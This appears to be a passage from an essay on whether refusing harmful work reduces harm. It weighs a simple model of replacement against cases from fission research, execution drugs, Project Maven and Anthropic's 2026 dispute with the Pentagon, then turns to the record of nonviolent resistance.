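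The inequality leaves out delay, scarce skill and the signal that a refusal sends. Let *d* be the share of the replacement's harm that a delay prevents, *s* the share of the work that the replacement can do despite having less skill, and *g* the harm that the refuser's example prevents elsewhere. Refusing then lowers expected harm when

*h* > *p* × *r* × (1 − *d*) × *s* − *g*.

With harms of 8 and 10, changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

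| Assumption | Refusing does less harm if the chance of replacement is below |
|---|---:|
| No delay, equal skill, no signal | 80% |
| Delay prevents a tenth of the replacement's harm | 89% |
| The replacement's lack of skill prevents a fifth of it | 100% |
| The example prevents 1 unit of harm elsewhere | 90% |
| The refusal provokes 1 unit of extra harm | 70% |

Delay helps only if something happens in the meantime. A laboratory that loses a month during a war may finish its work too late to affect the war, but a month lost in a thirty-year programme may prevent almost nothing. A specialist with rare skills is harder to replace, and the substitute may be less able. Even if the substitute does the job well, total weapons research may still fall. For example, the keener chemist might leave another weapons laboratory to take George's post.

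The chance of replacement also depends on how many others refuse. Suppose five other people could do George's job, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing it. The laboratory will find somebody 97% of the time. If each has a 90% chance of refusing, that falls to 41%. The first people to refuse therefore have the least direct effect on the work, and most of what they achieve comes from persuading others to refuse.

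### Physicists and the bomb

In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their uranium research quiet. Chemists in Berlin had just found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released two or more neutrons, these could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. On 2 February Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory was likely to look for those neutrons. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and suggested that physicists might hold back their results.

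Joliot-Curie's team found the neutrons and published in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found them separately at Columbia University, but delayed their papers while friends tried to arrange an agreement in America and Britain not to publish. Joliot-Curie declined to join. In April his team cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already received news of related work. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look feasible. By then the Americans had stopped waiting and published too.

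Two days after that French paper, the Hamburg scientists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of nuclear explosives. They might have written anyway, since fission was public knowledge and had been discovered in their own country. Szilard's difficulty was that several teams could do the experiment with ordinary laboratory equipment, and one published paper made everyone else's silence useless. In the model's terms, the chance of replacement was close to 100%, and the delay was a few weeks.

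A second attempt, in 1940, went better. American physicists and journal editors agreed to hold back papers on fission, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to withhold measurements showing that pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured impure graphite and got a discouraging result. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's result contributed to that choice, but Fermi's paper would certainly have helped him.

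The silence also gave the Soviets a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a project. Spies had already told Moscow about the British work, so Flyorov's letter was not the only warning. Even so, the episode is an example of the last row in the table, where refusing provokes some of the harm it aims to prevent.

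Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. Towards the end of 1944, James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, told him that the Germans had given up their effort. Rotblat asked to leave the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The first atomic test took place less than seven months later, and there is no sign that his departure delayed it. Thousands of people were working on the bomb, and most of the remaining work did not depend on him.

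Rotblat's example could not have influenced many colleagues, because he hid his reasons for leaving. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled agreeing to do so, and the other scientists heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. American security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. His influence came later, after he helped found the Pugwash conferences in 1957, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Leaving gave him moral authority in that work, although other founders of the disarmament movement had stayed at Los Alamos to the end, and people listened to them because they had built the bomb.

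### Wiener and the missile engineer

During the war, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out how to predict an aircraft's path from imperfect observations, so that gunners could aim ahead of it. An engineer at Boeing who was working on guided missiles later asked him for a copy of his report. Wiener said no, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter of refusal in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that he did not expect to publish future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

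Wiener admitted in his letter that the engineer could get the report elsewhere with enough effort, and that his own refusal could only be a protest as a matter of form. Two years later the report came out as a book, which any missile engineer could buy. Boeing went on to build the BOMARC anti-aircraft missile and the Minuteman nuclear missile, and other mathematicians extended Wiener's theory of prediction.

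Wiener could withhold his future work more effectively than his past work, since the Pentagon could copy a report that already existed. Nobody knows what military research lost by his refusal. He was one of the ablest mathematicians alive, so he may have been much harder to replace than an ordinary engineer. Missile guidance nevertheless improved enormously over the next two decades without him. His letter reached a large audience, and scientists still cite it, but it didn't start a general withdrawal from military research. The American armed forces remained major funders of science, including at his own university.

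### Drugs for executions

Suppliers' refusals have sometimes been much harder to get round. In 2010 most American states that executed prisoners used three drugs, beginning with the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. Only one American company, Hospira, made it. Hospira planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities insisted that none of the drug go to executioners. The company could not guarantee that, and in January 2011 it stopped making thiopental. The decision was partly the result of pressure from the Italian government, and it meant that hospitals lost the drug as well.

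States quickly switched to another sedative, pentobarbital. Its Danish maker, Lundbeck, responded in July 2011 by making distributors promise not to resell it to prisons, and the European Union tightened its export controls that December. One company after another imposed similar restrictions. In May 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, said that it "strongly objects to the use of its products as lethal injections" and restricted the sale of seven of them. By then no manufacturer with federal approval for a drug used in executions would openly supply it for that purpose.

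Some states responded by buying pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and don't need federal approval for each product. Legislatures passed secrecy laws so that campaigners couldn't identify the suppliers. Other states used midazolam, a weaker sedative. In 2014 executioners in Arizona gave Joseph Wood midazolam and a painkiller fifteen times, and he took nearly two hours to die. Oklahoma, Alabama and other states authorised suffocation with nitrogen, which Alabama first used in January 2024. South Carolina shot a prisoner in March 2025, and Idaho passed a law making the firing squad its main method from July 2026.

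Counts by the Death Penalty Information Center, which collects data on American executions, show how the total changed:

| Year | Executions in the United States |
|---|---:|
| 2010 | 46 |
| 2012 | 43 |
| 2014 | 35 |
| 2016 | 20 |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2024 | 25 |
| 2025 | 47 |

The drug makers caused at most part of the fall. Juries had been passing fewer death sentences since the late 1990s, courts halted many executions for other reasons, and the pandemic reduced the numbers in 2020 and 2021. Individual states give better evidence. South Carolina carried out no executions between May 2011 and September 2024, and officials said for much of that time that they couldn't obtain the drugs. They found pentobarbital only after the legislature promised suppliers secrecy in 2023. Ohio has executed nobody since July 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, has repeatedly postponed executions, citing the risk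 that drug companies would stop selling the state medicines for its patients if it used their products in executions.

DeWine's worry explains much of the companies' power. A state can't do without the pharmaceutical industry, so the companies could threaten far more than the loss of one sedative. Missouri had faced the same problem in 2013, when its governor cancelled an execution that would have used the anaesthetic propofol because European countries might have restricted exports to American hospitals.

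By 2025 the number of executions in the United States was back above its 2010 level, at 47. Florida carried out 19 of them, and it had kept enough drugs for lethal injection throughout. Companies' refusal to supply the drugs delayed executions in some states by more than a decade, and in that time some prisoners died naturally and others won their appeals. It also pushed executioners towards methods that may have caused more suffering. Refusing largely worked for a company that wanted to keep its products out of executions, but selling the original drug might have been better if the aim was to make every execution as painless as possible.

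### Architects and execution chambers

Architects have less to withhold. In 2003 Raphael Sperry, founder of Architects/Designers/Planners for Social Responsibility, began campaigning for architects to stop working on unjust prisons. According to Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), the campaign led the American Institute of Architects to ban its members from designing execution chambers or cells for long-term solitary confinement, starting in 2020.

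Opponents of such refusals argue that if states are going to build solitary cells anyway, an architect who cares about prisoners could reduce the harm by adding daylight or a view, which a less concerned architect might not bother to do. The case for taking the job is stronger here than in George's dilemma, because a good architect could make a prisoner's life more bearable by doing the work well, whereas George could reduce the harm from weapons research only by doing it badly.

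Sperry's campaigners answered that the quality of a prison's design matters less when the people inside should not be there. Their wider case, according to Prospect, is that kinder designs would help perpetuate an unjust system that reformers should be trying to shrink. The argument is strongest for an execution chamber, where better design can do little for the person who dies in it. For solitary cells, it depends on refusal leading to fewer of them, because otherwise prisoners spend just as many years in worse rooms.

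The ban gives weak grounds for that prediction. Membership of the institute is voluntary, and the state boards that license architects don't enforce its ethics code, so any licensed architect outside the institute can take the work. Execution chambers also need little architectural work. In 2022 South Carolina adapted its existing chamber for a firing squad for about $54,000. The ban is more useful as a signal, because it puts the profession's main organisation on record against practices that legislators and judges are still debating.

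Prospect also describes the case of Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student at MIT who was working with a team on algorithms to help courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that even a better algorithm would support an unjust practice, so her team instead built a tool to estimate the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty. Other programmers could still supply courts with the usual kind of algorithm, but the team's choice illustrates Glover's point that a scientist who turns down harmful work is free to do something better.

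### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven to find objects in drone footage with AI, and Google supplied some of the software. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter to say that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

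The Department continued Maven without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, took over work on the project in 2019 and later built the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers select targets. In 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, far more than Google's part of the original project. Although the employees changed what Google did, they had no visible effect on the Department's capabilities.

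Their success inside the company didn't last either. Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025. Five months later, the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Google's refusal had left the market to a company with no such objection. It didn't set a standard for the industry, and Google itself eventually returned to the market.

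### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The 2026 dispute over Anthropic concerned a narrower refusal. Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models), was willing to work with the military. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision…* that its model Claude was the first of its kind on the government's classified networks. Palantir had built Claude into the Maven Smart System. But Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons that attack without human intervention.

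Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute using the court's opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience accede to their request". Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that officials usually reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries. On 6 March his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

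Anthropic told Reuters that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, and he and President Trump accused the company of endangering American lives.

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within days of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI said its contract allowed all lawful purposes but included safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. If those safeguards hold, OpenAI will have refused much of what Anthropic refused, but in terms the Department could accept. Critics doubted that they would hold, because safeguards that refer to existing law don't prohibit anything the law allows.

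Claude was easier to replace because Google, OpenAI and xAI already had military agreements. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals were also calling small defence start-ups. Emil Michael, the Department's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. He said that Maven had switched months earlier, and that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quoted an unnamed official who said that work that took four hours on government systems took twenty minutes at home with Claude. That official blamed missing features in the Department's unclassified AI portal, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude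 was the better model.

In early October the Department stopped using Claude, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had no operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the substitutes Sankar named: models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar sells the system that had to change models, and Michael was defending his own department's decision, so both had reasons to play down any problems with the switch. Nobody has published a comparison of the military's work before and after it.

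The Department took about seven months to remove Claude, but this was not a delay as the model defines it. Anthropic had not switched Claude off, so officers could keep using it until they had something else. The Department needed the time to remove Claude, not to find a replacement.

However, Anthropic refused only two uses of Claude, mass surveillance and controlling autonomous weapons. Most of what the Department had to replace was work Anthropic allowed, such as sorting and analysing intelligence. ChatGPT now does this work, but that doesn't show that any model is being used for what Anthropic refused. Sankar denied that AI was choosing the military's targets. Anthropic may have lost the permitted work without anyone taking up the prohibited uses, or the Department may have used another company's model for them. Whether the refusal worked depends on which of these happened.

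The courts have split so far. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked a government-wide ban and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain risk designation made under another law. The majority thought the Department had reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

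The second ruling lets the Department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request, because it had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

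The punishment may influence other companies more than the refusal does. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Seventeen former national security officials, including Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, told the appeals court that its ruling would threaten every defence contractor. If they are right, the next company to object will expect to lose far more than one contract. A final victory for Anthropic would weaken that threat but would not require the Department to buy Claude.

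### Why some replacements took years

Whether someone else will replace a supplier that refuses depends on willingness as well as talent and equipment. Military officials replaced Anthropic and Google fairly easily because other companies sold similar products and wanted the work. Szilard faced rival laboratories that could do the same experiment. The states that ran out of execution drugs had money and legal authority, and many companies knew how to make pentobarbital, but for several years few were willing to supply them. A brand-name manufacturer gained almost nothing from selling to prisons and risked its reputation and its European business.

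This suggests that what the work would be worth to another supplier matters more than whether they could do it. A large defence contract attracts competitors even when the first supplier had good reasons to refuse, but an order for a few vials of sedative a year does not attract Pfizer. A refusal is therefore likely to last longest where the product is hard to make, offers little profit and embarrasses the seller. Frontier AI is very hard to make, but the companies that make it compete fiercely to sell it.

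Buyers also learn not to depend on one supplier. Michael told reporters that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, and that his first aim was now to have several. States that once depended on a single anaesthetic for executions have added nitrogen, firing squads and secret suppliers. A supplier is hardest to replace the first time it refuses, before the buyer has arranged an alternative. If Anthropic went back to supplying the Department and later objected to some other use, officers could switch to another model already running on the same system.

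## When pacifists faced armed opponents

Gene Sharp built his theory of nonviolent struggle on the idea that governments depend on their people's obedience. A government cannot replace its population the way the Pentagon replaced one company's AI model with others in about seven months. Sharp argued that unarmed people can defeat armed ones, and his case did not rest on violence being wrong. History offers some evidence on whether they can.

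### Sharp's theory of power

Sharp argues that the more closely a ruler wants to control a country, the more help he needs, because somebody has to inspect the factories, censor the letters and teach the approved lessons. In *The Dynamics of Nonviolent Action*, Randle (1994) suggests the slogan "Governments need people more than people need governments."

Even a ruler whose police stay loyal can't rely on punishment alone, because punishment restores his power only if it frightens people into cooperating again. For example, shooting a railway worker who refuses to work gets the trains running only if it scares other workers into running them.

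Organisation matters as much as courage, because a ruler can deal with isolated people one at a time. Sharp therefore looks for groups that can act independently of the state, such as churches, professions, trade unions and town councils. Where a dictator has destroyed or absorbed these, people may be unable to act together even if most of them hate him.

In the Albert Einstein Institution's *Civilian-Based Defense*, Sharp proposed that whole countries train for this kind of resistance to replace military defence. One of his examples is the Kapp Putsch of 1920, in which right-wing soldiers seized Berlin but gave up within days, after officials ignored their orders and workers went on strike.

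The Ruhr in 1923 was a harder test, because the opponent was a foreign army. France and Belgium occupied Germany's main coalfield to force it to pay reparations for the First World War, and German miners, railway workers and officials refused to work for them. The occupiers needed the miners, and at first they got far less coal than they wanted. But the strikers still needed to eat, and the German government printed money to support them, which helped to destroy its currency. After eight months it could no longer afford to continue and called off the resistance, with the troops still in place. The troops left later, after Britain and the United States had stepped in and Germany's payments had fallen. Sharp counts the result as mixed.

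Martin's sympathetic critique, *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), argues that Sharp's division of society into rulers and subjects suits a dictatorship much better than a market economy. If workers walk out of a factory, the owner can usually recruit others, and many people who suffer under an economic system also get a tolerable living from it. Martin adds that technology affects how long people can hold out. A community that can feed and shelter itself is harder to starve into submission, and people with telephones can organise more easily than people who have only television. The theory also doesn't predict what follows a victory. Iranians brought down the Shah in 1979 largely by nonviolent means, but the new government soon turned to repression with the help of the bureaucracy and army he left behind. Martin still thinks the theory is more useful to protesters than its academic rivals,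 because it offers them guidance on what to do.

### Attackers who don't need the population

Sharp's argument depends on the opponent wanting something the population supplies. He acknowledges that attackers who intend to kill a people, or to clear land for their own settlers, don't expect to rely on the inhabitants for long, so the inhabitants lose much of their leverage. He also doubts that ordinary civilian resistance would work against an enemy that wants only a naval base, an airport or a mine.

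Sharp replies that even these attackers may need cooperation for a while. Nazi doctrine treated the Slavs of the occupied Soviet Union as subhumans whom Germans would eventually drive out or exterminate. Yet in 1942 Wilhelm Kube, who governed Belarus, conceded that German forces could not control it without enlisting the population. That December, German commanders wrote that "Russia can be beaten only by Russians". Sharp infers that organised noncooperation could slow a genocide and give outsiders time to intervene.

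His evidence doesn't support much hope for the victims. While these officials were asking for Slavic help, German units were murdering the Jews of the same territory, and some of their local recruits took part. An occupier can need one group's cooperation and use it to kill another. Sharp is right that attacks aimed at land or genocide are a clear minority, but they include the cases that Niebuhr, Orwell and most later critics of pacifism had in mind.

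### Campaigns from 1900 to 2006

Sharp relied on examples, which anyone can choose to suit an argument. Maria Stephan and the political scientist Erica Chenoweth instead tried to count every major campaign. Their paper *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all sought to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. The study left out movements with mainly social or economic aims, such as the American civil rights movement.

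The researchers took the nonviolent campaigns from the scholarly literature, checked them against other sources, and asked specialists what was missing. Most of the violent campaigns came from a standard database of civil wars, which includes a war only if at least 1,000 people died in battle. The researchers classified a campaign as violent if it used a significant amount of violence.

To count as a success, a campaign had to have a discernible effect and achieve its stated aim within two years of ending. One that won major concessions, such as limited autonomy, counted as a limited success. All other campaigns counted as failures, including those still under way in 2006.

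By these rules, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Where the government responded with violence, nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. Stephan and Chenoweth think this is because more people will join a campaign that doesn't ask them to kill, and because soldiers are more reluctant to fire on its members. Mass defections from the security forces more than quadrupled the chance of success, and occurred in 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. But another test found no significant link between nonviolent methods and defections, so the part of the explanation about soldiers is less certain. In a 2019 Harvard Gazette interview, *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change*, Chenoweth put large, diverse and sustained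 participation first among the things a campaign needs, and shifts of loyalty second.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the book that followed the article, Chenoweth and Stephan again found nonviolent campaigns more than twice as effective as violent ones. The advantage was greatest against domestic rulers and slight in conflicts over territory. No nonviolent campaign for secession succeeded, and only four of the 41 violent ones did. Sharp's theory would predict something like this, since a government that wants a province for its land or oil can keep it without much help from the people who live there.

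The "3.5%" finding came from the same data. Chenoweth reported in 2013 that no campaign had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. In the United States that would now be about 12 million people. Chenoweth later found two exceptions, an armed revolt in Brunei in 1962 and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011, and called the figure a rule of thumb. Most successful campaigns never reached it. Very few campaigns have drawn such crowds, and those that did probably had wide support already, so the figure doesn't show that getting 3.5% of people into the streets causes a government to fall.

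Critics have focused on which campaigns the study included. A protest that the police break up in its first week rarely gets into the history books, so a list drawn from them will contain too many successes. Stephan and Chenoweth called this their study's major limitation, which was why they asked specialists about forgotten failures. The list of violent campaigns is also incomplete, because the 1,000-death rule leaves out rebellions that governments crushed early, but also any that won with little fighting.

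Organisers may also choose nonviolence where the government is already weak. The researchers adjusted for differences such as how democratic the government was, and found that nonviolent campaigns still did better. But organisers know things about their own rulers that aren't in any database, and people are more likely to strike if they know the ruler can't do without them.

Other critics object to the label "nonviolent" because many of these campaigns included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots made political liberalisation more likely in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. In 2020 Alexei Anisin added campaigns that he thought the original list had missed, and grouped campaigns with unarmed violence separately. He found that these succeeded at least as often as strictly nonviolent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth had conceded from the start that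 their labels simplified messy events, and said they classified each campaign by its main method. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock reported in 2015 that having an armed group fighting alongside a nonviolent campaign made no consistent difference to its success, and that campaigns with such a group tended to draw smaller crowds. Even if the critics are right about riots, mass unarmed action still has a good record, though this is more useful to someone choosing a strategy than to a pacifist.

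Nonviolent revolutions now succeed less often. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that their success rate had peaked at 65% in the 1990s and fallen below 34% since 2010. Violent campaigns had done much worse, at 8%. The average nonviolent campaign had also shrunk, from a peak of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s. Chenoweth thought that governments had learned to respond more cleverly, and that movements relied too much on marches and too little on strikes. Strikes are harder for a ruler to wait out than marches because they deprive him of something he needs.

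### Four refusals compared

Opponents differ in what they need, and averages don't show how much. In four well-known cases, people refused to fight or cooperate with a much more ruthless opponent.

| Case | What the adversary wanted | What it needed from those it threatened | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moriori, 1835 | Their land, then their forced labour | Food and care on arrival, little afterwards | Britain, which did almost nothing for decades |
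| Norwegian teachers, 1942 | Schools that taught Nazi doctrine | Trained teachers | The Allies, at war with Germany |
| Denmark's Jews, 1943 | Their removal | Nothing, though it needed other Danes | Neutral Sweden and the Allies |
| Germany's Jews, 1938 | Their property and their departure | Almost nothing | No country willing to intervene |

### The Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, 767 km from mainland New Zealand, had a law against killing, which they traced to an ancestor named Nunuku. In November and December 1835, a British ship brought about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama. According to the historical summary in the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021*, the tribes had heard that the islands were attractive and that the Moriori would offer little resistance. The overcrowded voyage left the newcomers very weak, and the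 Moriori, who didn't know that the tribes had come to take the land, nursed them back to health. While the invaders briefly depended on this help, withholding food and shelter might have stopped them.

Once the newcomers' intentions were clear, about 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. Davis and Solomon report in New Zealand's national encyclopedia that the younger men wanted to fight, since the Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's Law was a covenant with their gods, and the meeting upheld it. When the men went home, the invaders attacked.

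Solomon (2019), in *Moriori*, puts the Moriori population at about 1,700 in 1835. The invaders killed around 300 people in the first attacks and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863 from killing, despair and European diseases, and 101 Moriori were alive in 1862. By 1901, 31 lived on the main island. Descendants of one of the invading tribes disputed parts of the official history, but the committee that examined the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill* considered that history an accurate summary of what the Moriori and the Crown had agreed.

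Only Britain could have helped the Moriori. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020) records that James Busby, the British representative in New Zealand, warned in 1836 that the invasion would probably end in their "extermination or enslavement". The colonial authorities in New South Wales did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842, but a magistrate did not proclaim the Moriori free until 1863. In 1870 a court awarded more than 97% of the land to Māori, largely because they had conquered it before 1840.

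Fighting might not have saved the Moriori. They outnumbered the invaders, but the invaders had muskets and years of experience in war. Still, the Moriori's restraint did not make their attackers relent. The invaders used Moriori labour, which the Moriori could in principle have withheld, but the 900 invaders could grow and catch their own food and did not depend on it. The Moriori did keep their law, and Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* notes that they were later proud of not having killed a single Māori. Their descendants have revived their culture, and the trust that represents them had about 2,000 registered members in 2020.

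### Norway's teachers

Germany invaded Norway in April 1940 and defeated its army within two months. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Norwegian teachers prevent Nazi takeover of education, 1942*, most Norwegians then considered nonviolent resistance the only practical kind. In February 1942 Vidkun Quisling, the Norwegian Nazi who led the puppet government, ordered all teachers to join a new union that would make them teach Nazi doctrine.

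The teachers had already formed an underground network that passed messages in matchboxes and invisible ink (Norwegian SciTech News, *When 1100 teachers defied Hitler and won*, 2023). The network circulated a statement of refusal for each teacher to sign and send in. The Zinn Education Project's *Norwegian Teachers Resist Nazi Curriculum* reports that 12,000 of the country's 14,000 teachers refused to join, though *«Propaganda is rejected at school»* (Odini, 2021) gives a lower figure of 8,000 protesters. Quisling closed the schools for a month, and parents sent many letters in response. In March the police arrested more than 1,000 teachers, and the authorities sent about half of them to forced labour in the Arctic.

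Nazi teachers took over some classrooms, but there were far too few of them, and most of the teachers who were still free kept refusing. The prisoners' families secretly received the equivalent of the teachers' salaries, possibly from the Norwegian government in exile. The authorities released the last prisoners that autumn, and Quisling's union was never formed. The Nazis never produced the new curriculum they had talked about, though *Sami School History* mentions a few new textbooks that carried the party's ideology. The Future of Freedom Foundation's *Norway's Nonviolent Resistance in WWII* therefore slightly overstates the outcome when it claims that Norwegian schools never taught fascist propaganda.

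The teachers made up about 0.4% of Norway's population, far below Chenoweth's 3.5% threshold. They won because Quisling could not run Nazi schools without them. Germany wanted Norway mainly for its ports and the iron ore that passed through them, and the teachers could not withhold either. German troops stayed until Germany surrendered in May 1945.

The teacher Haakon Holmboe came home from prison on 20 November 1942. Six days later a ship left Oslo with more than 500 Norwegian Jews, most of whom the Germans murdered at Auschwitz. Norwegian police had carried out most of the arrests. The occupiers had to give way to the teachers because they needed them. They did not need the Jews, and the police, whom they needed for the deportation, obeyed.

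### The rescue of Denmark's Jews

Germany had more to lose in Denmark, where it had left the government in office after the invasion of 1940 and where farms supplied a good deal of Germany's food. In August 1943, after a wave of strikes and sabotage, the Germans demanded harsher measures. The Danish government refused and stopped functioning. The German authorities then planned to seize the country's Jews on the night of 1 October.

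Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, leaked the date of the planned deportation to Danish politicians, who warned the Jewish community. Danes hid their Jewish neighbours in homes, churches and hospitals, and fishermen took about 7,200 of them across the narrow strait to Sweden, which had announced it would accept them all. The Germans caught and deported fewer than 500. Bernstein's *Violence* quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought the story showed the "enormous power potential inherent in non-violent action".

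The rescue of Denmark's Jews shows what bystanders can do, but the Jews had no leverage over the Germans. Other Danes had some, because they supplied food and kept the country quiet, as Germany wanted. Danish police would not help with the arrests, and the German forces in Denmark showed little enthusiasm for them. The rescue also depended on Duckwitz's leak and on neutral Sweden being a few miles away. In the Netherlands, workers held a large strike against the persecution of Jews in February 1941. The Germans crushed it within days and went on to murder about three-quarters of the country's Jews, with much help from Dutch officials.

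Bulgaria, a German ally, is another example of how much depended on local help. The Consistent Life Network's *Would Nonviolence Work on the Nazis?* (2017) credits a mass protest in Sofia on 24 May 1943 with preventing the deportation of Bulgaria's Jews. Bulgarian bishops and politicians had also objected. But two months earlier, Bulgarian officials had rounded up more than 11,000 Jews in Bulgarian-occupied parts of Greece and Yugoslavia and handed them to the Germans. Those Jews were not Bulgarian citizens, and far fewer Bulgarians spoke up for them.

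### Gandhi's advice and Buber's reply

In November 1938, two weeks after Nazi mobs attacked Jews across Germany, Mohandas Gandhi published an article on how German Jews should respond. If he were a German Jew, he wrote, he would claim Germany as his home, refuse to leave or accept discrimination, and dare the authorities to shoot or imprison him. He acknowledged that Hitler might respond with a general massacre, but thought even that could become a day of thanksgiving and joy if the Jews had prepared their minds for voluntary suffering. He compared their position with that of Indians in South Africa, where he had developed his methods.

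The philosopher Martin Buber, who had left Germany for Jerusalem, replied to Gandhi in February 1939. He had seen German Jews resist nonviolently without making any impression on their persecutors. Nonviolence might bring unfeeling people to their senses, he wrote, but "a diabolic universal steamroller cannot thus be withstood". He argued that suffering persuades only if someone sees it, and Jews were dying unnoticed in concentration camps. He also rejected the comparison with South Africa, where about 150,000 Indians could count on the support of more than 200 million people in India. There is no sign that Gandhi received the letter.

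Buber was right about Gandhi's method. Gandhi's followers could strike, and Britain could not govern India without Indian clerks, soldiers and taxpayers. By 1938 the Nazis had expelled Jews from most public jobs and were trying to force them out of the country, so a Jew who refused to work for the state was giving the Nazis what they wanted.

In *Pacifist rejoinders to the 'Hitler question'*, Christoyannopoulos (2026) offers a better pacifist answer than Gandhi's. He argues that Jews should not have had to resist alone, because the Nazis needed other Germans to cooperate in the genocide, or at least to ignore it. The regime hid the killing partly because it worried about public opinion. When churchmen protested against the murder of disabled patients, Hitler halted the central programme in August 1941, although doctors went on killing patients less openly until the end of the war. In early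 1943, non-Jewish women in Berlin demonstrated for the release of their Jewish husbands, and the police let the men go. Historians disagree about whether the Gestapo had meant to deport them.

The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung called this kind of influence the "great chain of nonviolence". People an oppressor doesn't need may still be able to influence people it does need, as Danish Jews influenced their neighbours. In Germany the chain broke early because most non-Jewish Germans did nothing. Christoyannopoulos thinks larger, better-planned resistance would have achieved more. It might have, particularly in the early 1930s, but no Jew deciding what to do in 1938 could rely on such resistance.

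### Einstein's 2%

Albert Einstein once thought that a small minority could prevent war by refusing to serve. In a speech in New York in December 1930, he said that if just 2% of the men called up declared that they would not fight, governments would be powerless, because they would not dare to imprison so many. Young pacifists began wearing badges marked "2%".

In October 1939, about 2.2% of the men in Britain's first wartime registration said they objected to fighting. The government sent them before tribunals, which assigned many of them to civilian or noncombatant work, and it raised an army from the rest. By the summer of 1940, after the fall of France, fewer than 0.6% objected.

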